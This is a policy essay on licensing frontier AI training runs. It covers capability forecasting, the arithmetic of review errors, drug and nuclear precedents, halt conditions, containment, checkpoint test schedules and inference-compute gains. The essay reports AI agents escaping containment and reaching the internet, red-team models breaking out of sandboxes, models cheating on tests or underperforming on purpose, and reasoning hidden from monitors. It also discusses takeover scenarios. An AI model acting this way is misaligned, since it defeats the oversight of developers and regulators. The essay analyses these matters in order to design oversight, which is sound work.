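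Reinforcement learning makes the forecast even harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which post-training brought out latent abilities and led to large differences in ability between models with similar compute. A trial that stops after pre-training therefore misses much of what the finished model will do, so the developer should put its trial models through a scaled-down version of every later stage. A single trial may also be misleading. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, abilities generally appear at similar stages when researchers repeat a run, but some runs differ substantially.

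The same survey describes an attempt to predict whether a model will memorize a particular passage of its training data. A false alarm wastes an inexpensive trial run, while a miss means paying for a full model that leaks the passage. For a licensing agency, a miss is even worse relative to a false alarm, so the agency should prefer forecasts that overestimate danger.

### How predictable the models of 2026 were

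A reviewer can also test the developer's previous model, which the developer knows well. Two models from 2026 give an idea of how much such tests would have revealed about the next model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, which had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anyone forecasting from the trend would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview much later. A reviewer who assumed that any new model might be a year ahead of the trend would have been prepared for it.

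UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured the same jump with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts. A reviewer who asked only whether the old model could finish the attack would have missed that it was already getting halfway through on average.

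Tests on an unfinished model can also mislead. An early version of Mythos Preview performed about as well as GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April was much stronger.

The second case is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for hacking ability. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, the company announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical," for Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skills, compares the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the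 hardest category. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty grades were probably not a very good basis for forecasting.

In both cases, tests on earlier models showed the direction of the change but badly understated its size. OpenAI had far more information than any agency would, and it still had to pause work already under way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after developers have built and released a system. An agency could allow for such surprises by requiring the precautions suited to a model one level more dangerous than forecast. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed Critical-level security before it started training Astra.

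### The safety case and the decision

A developer can argue that a training run is safe because the model won't be capable of serious harm, or because the developer's controls would hold even if it were. Before training, the first argument rests entirely on forecasts, while the second rests largely on things an inspector can test. An agency should therefore give the second more weight, although nobody can test controls against a model much more capable than any that exists.

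Regulators in some other industries set numerical limits on risk, and Koessler and colleagues give examples in their paper on risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle a decision and would rely mainly on measured capabilities. That is sensible for a finished model, but before training starts a reviewer has only forecasts of capabilities.

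The agency could refuse the application, approve the whole run, or approve it in stages. With staged approval, it might allow a trial run first, then pre-training up to a fixed amount of compute, then reinforcement learning once it has tested the pre-trained model. The developer would have spent more by each stage, which would make it harder for the agency to say no. The agency and the developer should therefore agree in writing, before the first stage, on the test results that would stop the next one. American law may also favor an early refusal. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, due process requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model. A refusal before training probably takes less from the developer than an order to abandon a half-finished model.

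Smith considers several places to put an American licensing body. The Commerce Department knows chips and export controls and houses the government's AI testing institute. The Energy Department has supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience with nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. Smith finds drawbacks in every option. Wherever it is placed, the body will need its own technical staff, money for computing, and the power to act quickly. Smith would also let it license different companies for different activities. For instance, Microsoft could need a license for a data center, and OpenAI could need one to train a model there and another to release it.

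Whoever decides on applications should publish the criteria. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration declined to do so for its voluntary framework. In July, after the government had held back models and then let them return, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release." That complaint is fair when the standard is secret, and a company applying before it has a model would have even less information to work with.

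### What errors in review would cost

Some invented numbers help to show what an agency is choosing between. Suppose that 1 application in 50 would produce a dangerous system, that review misses 20% of the dangerous ones, and that it wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The chance that any one application is both dangerous and missed is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. Over 50 applications, the chance of at least one miss is

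1 − (1 − 0.004)^50 ≈ 18%

That is the risk over two and a half years at about 20 applications a year, roughly the rate implied by Epoch AI's forecast for runs above 10^26 FLOP. Without review, the risk would be 64%. The agency would also refuse about five of the 49 safe runs (10%), and only about one refusal in seven would be correct.

A stricter agency would miss fewer dangerous runs and refuse more safe ones. The table compares four policies, all with invented error rates.

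| Policy | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs flagged | Chance of at least one miss in 50 applications | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 0% | 64% | 0 |
| Moderate review | 20% | 10% | 18% | 5 |
| Strict review | 5% | 40% | 5% | 20 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49 |

Moving from moderate to strict review cuts the chance of a miss by 13 percentage points but keeps 15 more safe models from the public. Someone who thinks a miss could end human control would easily accept that trade, but someone who expects an expensive accident might not.

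The figures also depend on how common dangerous runs are. If only 1 run in 1,000 were dangerous, moderate review would have about a 1% chance of approving a dangerous run over 50 applications, and it would still refuse five safe runs. Fewer than 1 refusal in 100 would be correct, and developers would have good reason to resent the process.

Errors may also come in clusters. The 18% figure assumes that each dangerous run has a separate chance of getting past the reviewers. If there is instead a 20% chance that the reviewers' whole method cannot detect the danger that matters, the chance of at least one miss falls to about 13%, but every dangerous run gets through when the method fails. Using two quite different methods, such as capability forecasts and attempts to break the controls, would guard against this better than applying one method twice.

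Staged approval helps when the agency wrongly flags a safe training run. If the agency lets the applicant do a trial run and apply again, the safe run is delayed by some weeks instead of blocked.

An agency could not learn its error rates from experience alone, because a refused run never produces a model to test. It could learn something by making forecasts about the models it approves and checking the forecasts afterward. It should therefore require each applicant to submit written forecasts and report how they turned out.

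### How drug and nuclear regulators decide in advance

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, describes its system as approval regulation. The regulator requires tests and can veto the next step based on the results. Carpenter and Ezell argue that these two powers reinforce each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves. They also try to keep a good reputation with the regulator because their profits depend on its approving a stream of new drugs. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that a large technology company can treat fines as a budget item, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug without approval.

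Both incentives would work for training licenses. A frontier developer would need approval again for its next model within months, and a reputation for careless forecasts or broken promises would hurt it badly.

People who propose an "FDA for AI" usually have in mind the FDA's decision to let a drug onto the market. A training license is more like the FDA's earlier permission to begin trials in people. At that point nobody knows whether the drug works, but the company has made the molecule and tested it on animals, and the first human trial involves a small group whom doctors can watch. Before a training run, the model doesn't exist, so the nearest thing to an animal test is testing a smaller model, and researchers don't know how well those results apply to a larger one.

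Drug regulators also know what to look for. Toxicologists have studied liver damage for decades and can measure it early, and trials are large enough to show how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of such indicators for catastrophic AI risk one of the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation, along with the difficulty of enforcing it. Trials are also designed around harms that people have already imagined. Regulators ran stress tests on American mortgage finance before 2008, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices.

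The FDA now approves many drugs on stand-in measures, such as whether a tumor shrinks, because waiting to see who survives takes years. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm take months, so the idea is to predict the result for a new model from its scores on public benchmarks:

harmful uplift ≈ β₁ × (benchmark 1) + β₂ × (benchmark 2) + …

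Researchers would estimate each β, the weight on a benchmark, from experiments with older models. Before a training run, an agency could put the new model's forecast scores into the formula. This method might work for help with hacking or biological weapons, which researchers can study in controlled experiments. It can't work for takeover, because there are no past takeovers to estimate the weights from.

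Carpenter and Ezell also point to a difference between drugs and AI models that favors licensing before training. There is little risk that anyone will seize and use a drug that failed its trials, but a thief can copy a model that failed its tests and run it the same day. They ask whether AI regulators should therefore require approval for large training runs, a step earlier than product release, and leave the question open.

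Nuclear licensing is a closer precedent for approving something that doesn't exist yet. Under its traditional two-step process, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a preliminary safety analysis before it issues a construction permit, and a final analysis before the operator can load fuel. Staged approval of a training run could likewise use a preliminary and a final safety case.

The comparison with reactors does not hold during construction. Engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate much of a reactor's behavior from its design, and a half-built reactor contains no fuel. A model gains abilities as it trains, so it could be dangerous before training ends, and its developer learns what it can do only by testing it. The check before training therefore has to assess some of the risks that nuclear regulators leave to the operating license, with much worse evidence.

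American drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form. In 1906, Congress gave the government power to remove harmful drugs from sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and drug makers had to prove effectiveness only from 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could learn in the same gradual way, starting with lighter rules. But they concede that a severe enough disaster might be hard to escape, and that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start.

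### Objections from critics of licensing

Smith, who favors licensing, admits that most people who understand machine learning work in companies and universities, so government reviewers would know less than the applicants. The 2026 cases add to the worry because even the applicant didn't know what Astra could do. An extreme version of this objection holds that licensing is an empty formality, since neither applicants nor reviewers can predict what a model will do.

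Defenders of licensing can partly answer this by pointing out that the agency doesn't have to predict the model's abilities itself. The applicant has to persuade the agency that the applicant's own prediction is justified and that it has prepared for being wrong. Outsiders can be better than insiders at judging the applicant's argument and preparations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies of AI companies, gave one policy 0% for its efforts to discover unknown kinds of risk because the policy described no procedure for doing so. A reviewer can notice a missing procedure without much technical skill. But the forecasts would still prove little, and an agency that admitted this would refuse a great many runs.

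Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case that licensing helps incumbents in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023. If only a few licensed companies could build the best models, thousands of products would depend on those models and inherit their flaws. The companies would also gain influence over what people read and believe. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the industry's lobbying for licenses as an attempt to capture the regulator. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that in May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, later raised a similar suspicion in *The Myths of Mythos*, which attributes some of the alarm over Anthropic's hacking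 models to a publicity campaign in support of regulatory capture.

A high threshold would spare small firms, which can't afford such runs anyway, but firms just big enough to need a license would still bear the heaviest burden. If an application cost a hypothetical $5 million to prepare, it would add 7% to the cost of a $70 million run but only 0.5% to that of a $1 billion run. Carpenter's point about reputation also favors established companies, because newcomers have no record to show. The agency could reduce this advantage by lending newcomers its own testers, publishing sample applications, and barring its senior reviewers from taking jobs with applicants for some years. It probably couldn't remove the advantage, so anyone who fears a few companies holding great power more than a sudden takeover has reason to oppose licensing.

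Critics also expect licensing to slow research. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe opponents of regulating models as wanting developers to be free to experiment and the law to deal with harmful uses. If a $70 million run takes ten weeks, a delay that left the chips idle for eight weeks would cost $56 million, but a company would normally use them to serve customers or train smaller models in the meantime. Belfield argues that developers already assess the risks of a frontier run, so sharing that work with a government adds little. This is persuasive for approvals that arrive on time, but it doesn't address the larger loss, which is the five or twenty safe runs that the agency would refuse in the table above.

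Experts have not been enthusiastic either. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American specialists over three rounds in early 2025 about 11 kinds of measure. The specialists rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may act as the least promising. They rated voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks as the most promising. But they answered more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they were judging partly what was feasible in American politics, which has since moved some way toward control.

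Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, arguing that precautionary restrictions need an especially strong justification because they burden companies for harms that other people might cause. They also consider such restrictions brittle, because one breakthrough that makes training cheap would undo them. They would rather build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from attacks, through measures such as AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids and better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

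Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strong on misuse by criminals, who will probably get capable models within months whatever a licensing agency does. It is much weaker on a fast takeover that begins inside a developer's own data center, which might leave nobody able to recover. They think that scenario is unlikely, and in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) they warned that drastic measures based on it would make matters worse. Much of the disagreement over licensing is therefore about the share of large runs that would produce something nobody could stop, which was an invented figure in the error arithmetic.

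## Monitoring a licensed run and stopping it

An agency approves a training run based on forecasts in the application, but the run lasts for months, and each week produces better evidence than those forecasts. The agency can act on that evidence only if the license gives it the power to. A license could require the developer to pause for tests at fixed points, halt if the model reaches certain abilities, keep the model isolated, report incidents, and get approval again before staff use the model. OpenAI now does a version of most of these things voluntarily, so a regulator could copy its practices and learn from some of its failures.

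### Where training pauses for tests

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a run, partly so that a hardware fault doesn't erase weeks of work. Testers can run a checkpoint much as they would run the finished model. A license would name the checkpoints at which training must wait for test results.

Tests can be far apart in pre-training, because a raw model is bad at carrying out long tasks. Reinforcement learning needs closer monitoring because it teaches the model to act, often with tools, and OpenAI's agent reached the internet during this stage in September. The license should also reserve a share of the run's compute for testing, since a developer in a hurry has an incentive to test as little as it can.

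Between checkpoints, the agency could watch the model's prediction error, or loss, which developers track anyway. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. If the loss falls well below the forecast in the application, the agency could bring the next checkpoint forward.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a more ambitious use of loss (Pachocki, 2026). He publishes the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and suggests that AI companies adopt common limits, which no company would cross until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone.

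Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but doubted that loss alone could support a limit. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures are not comparable. A cap on pre-training might also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

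The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. During that time, the best score on a broad capability index began rising 90% faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates this change to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. An agency that monitored only loss would have missed the speedup.

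Companies' figures are not comparable, but this matters less for a license because the agency would compare each run with the same developer's forecast. The figures also don't capture reinforcement learning, which matters just as much under a license, so once pre-training ends the agency has to rely on tests of what the model can do.

### What should trigger a halt

OpenAI already has one rule that resembles a halt condition. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whatever the plans for releasing it. In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra because the model might be Critical. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach that level in cybersecurity.

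But OpenAI decides whether its own rule applies. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Under a license, the agency would make the final decision. The license should also set in advance the capability level at which training must stop, and that level should be well below the dangerous one because tests tend to underestimate what a model can do.

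Loss is a poor basis for that level. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70, for example, would be a guess about abilities that nobody has seen.

Some halt conditions should concern the model's behavior, so that an attempt to leave its environment, interfere with a test or disable monitoring stops the run even if the model's scores are unremarkable. The hard part is deciding what to do while staff are still unsure, and the rule OpenAI adopted in August is a good template. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security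 boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it covers.

That rule requires staff to justify continuing, whereas in June they saw a warning and let the evaluation go on. In September, monitoring flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the August rule applied to that alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

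### Containment and the 35-second halt

OpenAI set out its current controls on 18 November. It does not yet trust alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies on isolation and monitoring, and frontier training has no live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of isolation. Sandboxes limit what each model can touch, virtual machines separate its work from the computers underneath, and network boundaries cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, the system automatically stops the job and calls the security team.

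OpenAI keeps testing its training environment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists what they have found, which includes escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better for OpenAI to find these holes than for a model in training to do so. But the attackers are existing models, so when they fail to break out, that is weaker evidence that the environment would contain the stronger model being trained.

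OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for carrying out the halt. It connects every research job in which a model produces output, and it stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. The delay comes from how often jobs check that they still have permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

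This is a good design for a license to require, particularly the rule that failure means stopping, but it shortens only the last step, which is carrying out the decision to stop. In September the slow step was making that decision, which took people about 250 times as long as the new system would need to carry it out. Control Room also works by stopping the model's output. That is enough to stop reinforcement learning, which depends on the output, but pre-training doesn't and would presumably need a separate switch. Nor could Control Room stop a copy of the weights outside OpenAI's systems.

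### Permission before staff use the model

OpenAI treats research, staff use and public release as separate stages, and a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards to move from one to the next. When staff use begins, the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around safety restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. The company continues to monitor all of the model's activity afterward.

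Those tests can still miss a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited group of staff used a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

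An agency should therefore approve staff use in steps, starting with a small group and ordinary work. Letting the model work on AI research should need separate permission, because that work could speed up the building of its successor. Some proposals would also require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for internal research. Lorica doubts this would help, since public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to research tools and training systems. Such a rule would also expose customers to a model before its developer had tried it at length, which seems like the wrong order if the worry is takeover.

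Incident reports let the agency learn from every developer's mistakes. OpenAI investigates any failure of its safeguards, even if the failure did no harm, and lets any employee nominate an incident for publication. Its internal safety group settles disagreements about whether to publish. A licensed developer should have to tell the agency about all such failures before it decides what to tell the public. The July agents got out through a service for fetching software packages, and many companies run similar services. An agency that heard about the escape in the first few days could have warned OpenAI's competitors.

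### What other developers do

No other developer appears to have published its training controls in as much detail as OpenAI, but Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. Lorica reported in early November that Anthropic had begun giving METR's researchers access much like an employee's, and Kaplan's December post calls for evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announces a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, including rules on resolving disputes, publishing findings and conflicts of interest. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but The Rupture Brief noted that they named no outside body to check those limits.

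An agency short of technical staff could rely on these evaluators. Companies can presumably end the evaluators' access at will under present arrangements, but a license could make that access a condition of training. Lorica recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky securities got top grades. To avoid a similar conflict of interest, the licensing agency should choose the evaluators itself and recover the cost from applicants.

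### What checkpoint tests can miss

A model may be dangerous under conditions that testers don't try. OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Testers who tried one agent for an afternoon would learn little about what 10,000 could do in a week. The agency should ask how the developer plans to use the model in research, then test it at close to the planned scale.

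The model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, as recent models sometimes can. It might follow the rules only during tests, or score badly on purpose so that training continues. METR looked for this kind of deliberate underperformance in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system read through the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that underperformance was unlikely, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading. METR expected that extending the method to more capable models would take considerable work.

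Reading a model's reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects the model's motives, and it may not. OpenAI now assesses how easy each model is to monitor, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Testers can also make a test look like ordinary work by drawing it from real sessions, as OpenAI does with its coding records. Or they can train a copy of the model on the skill being tested, which makes it harder for the model to deliberately underperform. None of these methods would reliably expose a model that was good enough at hiding, so a clean result should count for less as models get more capable.

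### How often to test if capability keeps doubling

Suppose a model passes a checkpoint just below the halt level. It keeps improving until the next checkpoint, and it must not reach the dangerous level before then. The longest safe interval is

T = d × log₂(M ÷ E) − L

- *T* is the number of days of training between checkpoints.
- *d* is the number of days in which capability doubles.
- *M* is how many times more capable a model at the dangerous level is than one at the halt level.
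- *E* is how many times more capable the model is than the tests suggest.
- *L* is the number of days that training continues while testers work. If training pauses for the tests, *L* is zero.

Suppose the halt level is a quarter of the dangerous level (*M* = 4) and tests find only half of what the model can do (*E* = 2). Then log₂(4 ÷ 2) = 1, so the agency must test at least once per doubling. Suppose also that each round of testing and deciding takes ten days.

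| Doubling time | Longest interval if training pauses for tests | Share of the time spent paused | Longest interval if training continues during tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 days | 106 days | 9% | 96 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 25% | 20 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 59% | None is safe |
| 1 day | 1 day | 91% | None is safe |

The top row uses the recent trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, estimates that this length doubles every 3.5 months. That trend compares finished models, and capability can grow much faster within a single run. If a two-month stage of reinforcement learning quadrupled a model's capability, that capability would be doubling every 30 days, as in the second row.

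Better tests would help as much as more frequent ones. If the tests found everything the model could do (*E* = 1), every interval in the second column would double. If they found only a quarter of it (*E* = 4), the margin would be gone and no testing schedule would be safe.

The pace can also change faster than a regulator revises its rules. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. An agency that wanted a test each time the loss fell by 0.01 would have needed one every five and a half months before the change and one every 23 days since. The change may be partly an artifact, since OpenAI measured the loss on a small dataset, but an agency would have to act before it knew.

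A fast takeover is worse than any row of the table because the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes 30 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes 60 days. An agency that tested the model on day 30 would find that it had doubled once, as forecast. By the next test, on day 60, all the later doublings would have happened.

Checkpoints would be safer if they depended on the model's progress instead of the calendar. The developer could continuously run automated tests that use little compute, and stop for a full round whenever the scores had risen by a set amount. Permission to train could also expire every few days unless the agency renewed it, so the run would stop if the agency was slow or confused. This applies the principle behind Control Room to the regulator as well as the machines. This scheme would still fail against a jump between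 two automated tests, or against a model that could hide its progress from them. If a developer's own forecast put the doubling time at a week or less, the agency should refuse the next stage, because even a perfect schedule would leave the run paused for more than half the time.

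## Covering capabilities gained after training

A training run can pass every checkpoint and still produce a model that becomes dangerous a year later. If someone gives the model more time to reason, better tools or copies of itself to work with, it can do things nobody saw in testing, even though its weights have not changed. A license that covers only the training run would not address these new capabilities.

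### How a finished model gets better

The simplest way to improve a model's capabilities after training is to let it reason for longer. A language model writes one token at a time, and if it writes out its intermediate steps, it can build on them, detect mistakes and try another approach. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software around it replaces older text with a summary to let the model continue.

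Repeated attempts also help, but only if something can recognize the successful one. One can quickly check whether code passes its tests or an attack gets into a computer, but nobody can check a business strategy that quickly. Repetition also doesn't help with a task the model has no chance of solving.

Better scaffolding can make a model explore a problem more sensibly. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a test in which a model has to rebuild an existing program by running it and watching what it does. With a bare scaffold that only let the model type commands, it ran one program 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the checks. With a better scaffold, it ran the same program 43 times, and its copy passed 68%.

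A scaffold can also split a task among several copies of the model, each of which starts fresh and reports back. In the same experiments, giving copies jobs designed for the task, such as comparing the new program's output with the original's, raised scores by four to six points, while giving them generic jobs, such as design or testing, lowered scores. The teams had only a few specialists, so these results are weak evidence about the thousands of agents that OpenAI has run together.

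Further training changes the weights but can be very cheap, as Thomson Reuters found when it adapted an open model for legal work.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared five kinds of enhancement by their compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have improved the model by the same amount. Most enhancements were worth more than five times the training compute, and some more than 20 times. This measure is still useful, but the figures are mainly of historical interest because the models of 2023 could not work for hours as agents.

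### Gains measured in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments keep the model fixed and change the compute or scaffold it runs with. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models far larger token budgets than the usual tests allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. Hu and colleagues ran ten open models with a bare scaffold and with a full commercial-grade one. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its own results on hacking tasks in *More compute, more capability*.

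| What changed | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task, 2.5 million to 50 million | Hacking tasks | Length of task that the latest models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Tokens per task, 1 million to 10 million | FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 11.7 points |
| Tokens per task, 64,000 to 5 million | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 points |
| Tokens per task, 16 million to 30 million | SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.3 points |
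| Many submissions instead of one | Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 points |
| Bare scaffold to Claude Code | ProgramBench (writing whole programs) | 7.6 to 9.5 points |
| Bare scaffold to OpenCode, strongest models | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.6 to 2.7 points |

The hacking result should worry a licensing agency most. Testing with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. The sevenfold increase from giving the same models more tokens equals 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that rate. An agency that tested only at the lower limit would have underestimated what a patient attacker could get from the models by about a year of progress.

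The gains behind these averages vary a lot. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 problems, and the gain differed widely between models. Software repair scores barely improved because the usual tests already allow millions of tokens. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens had raised scores on software tests by about 25%. Scores on health questions rose by only 0.3 points, even with hundreds of times more tokens.

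According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on a software repair benchmark by almost 40%, and even the newest model with a basic scaffold could not match the previous generation's best agent. The difference has since shrunk, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy. Results on ProgramBench, where models write whole programs, favor the second explanation, because only the strongest models benefited consistently from the more complex scaffold. An attempt to overpower people would be long and open-ended, so it would resemble writing a whole program more than fixing one bug.

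Choosing the wrong scaffold can badly mislead a tester. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a software benchmark with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that, on a test of computer tasks, Claude beat GPT in one scaffold and lost in three others, by as much as 30 points. Spending more did not reliably raise scores either. An agency that tests every applicant's model in one standard scaffold could therefore rank the more dangerous model as the safer one.

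### Exchanging training for inference

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos estimated how much training compute a developer can replace with inference compute in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. A developer that spends 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute on a request than is normal for the model can usually get the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. The gains level off beyond that, except in math and coding, where 10^5 to 10^6 times more inference compute cuts the training compute needed by a factor of 10^3 to 10^4.

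A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have roughly 90 billion weights if its developer balanced size against data in the standard way. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, or on the order of 10^11 FLOP. If the developer uses 1,000 times as much compute, or 10^14 FLOP for each token of the final answer, the model should perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. (Pistillo and Villalobos go up to 10^15 in their own example, more than their rule requires.) Under a licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this developer would not have needed a license.

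The price per task can be estimated from Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a long task normally takes a million tokens.

| System | FLOP per long task | Cost per long task |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 model, normal use | 10^17 | $0.07 |
| 10^24 model, 1,000 times more inference | 10^20 | $70 |
| 10^26 model, normal use | 10^18 | $0.70 |

The larger model costs ten times as much per token because it has about ten times as many weights. Actual prices would be higher, since chips run less efficiently when they generate text, but the proportions should hold. A developer who skips the large run saves about $69 million but pays about $69 extra for each long task, so skipping it is cheaper up to a million tasks. A company with hundreds of millions of customers would pass that number quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore think that evading a threshold this way may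 not make business sense.

Time is another constraint. If the model did all the extra reasoning in a single chain, a million-token task would grow to a billion tokens and take 116 days at an assumed 100 tokens per second. Most of the extra compute therefore has to go into parallel attempts. This is one reason the exchange rate extends so much further in math and coding, where a computer can check the attempts.

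The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep could do about seven of the $70 tasks a day at half speed. That limit is loosening as inference gets cheaper. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. At that rate, the $70 task would cost $7 after 18 months.

### How many tasks a takeover would need

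If a few thousand excellent pieces of work would be enough, cost is not an obstacle. Ten thousand long tasks at $70 each cost $700,000, or 1% of the cost of the large run. Breaking into important computer systems might be work of this kind, because an attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target and use only the attempt that succeeds. Practicing on the real target is harder, since each failure may raise an alarm.

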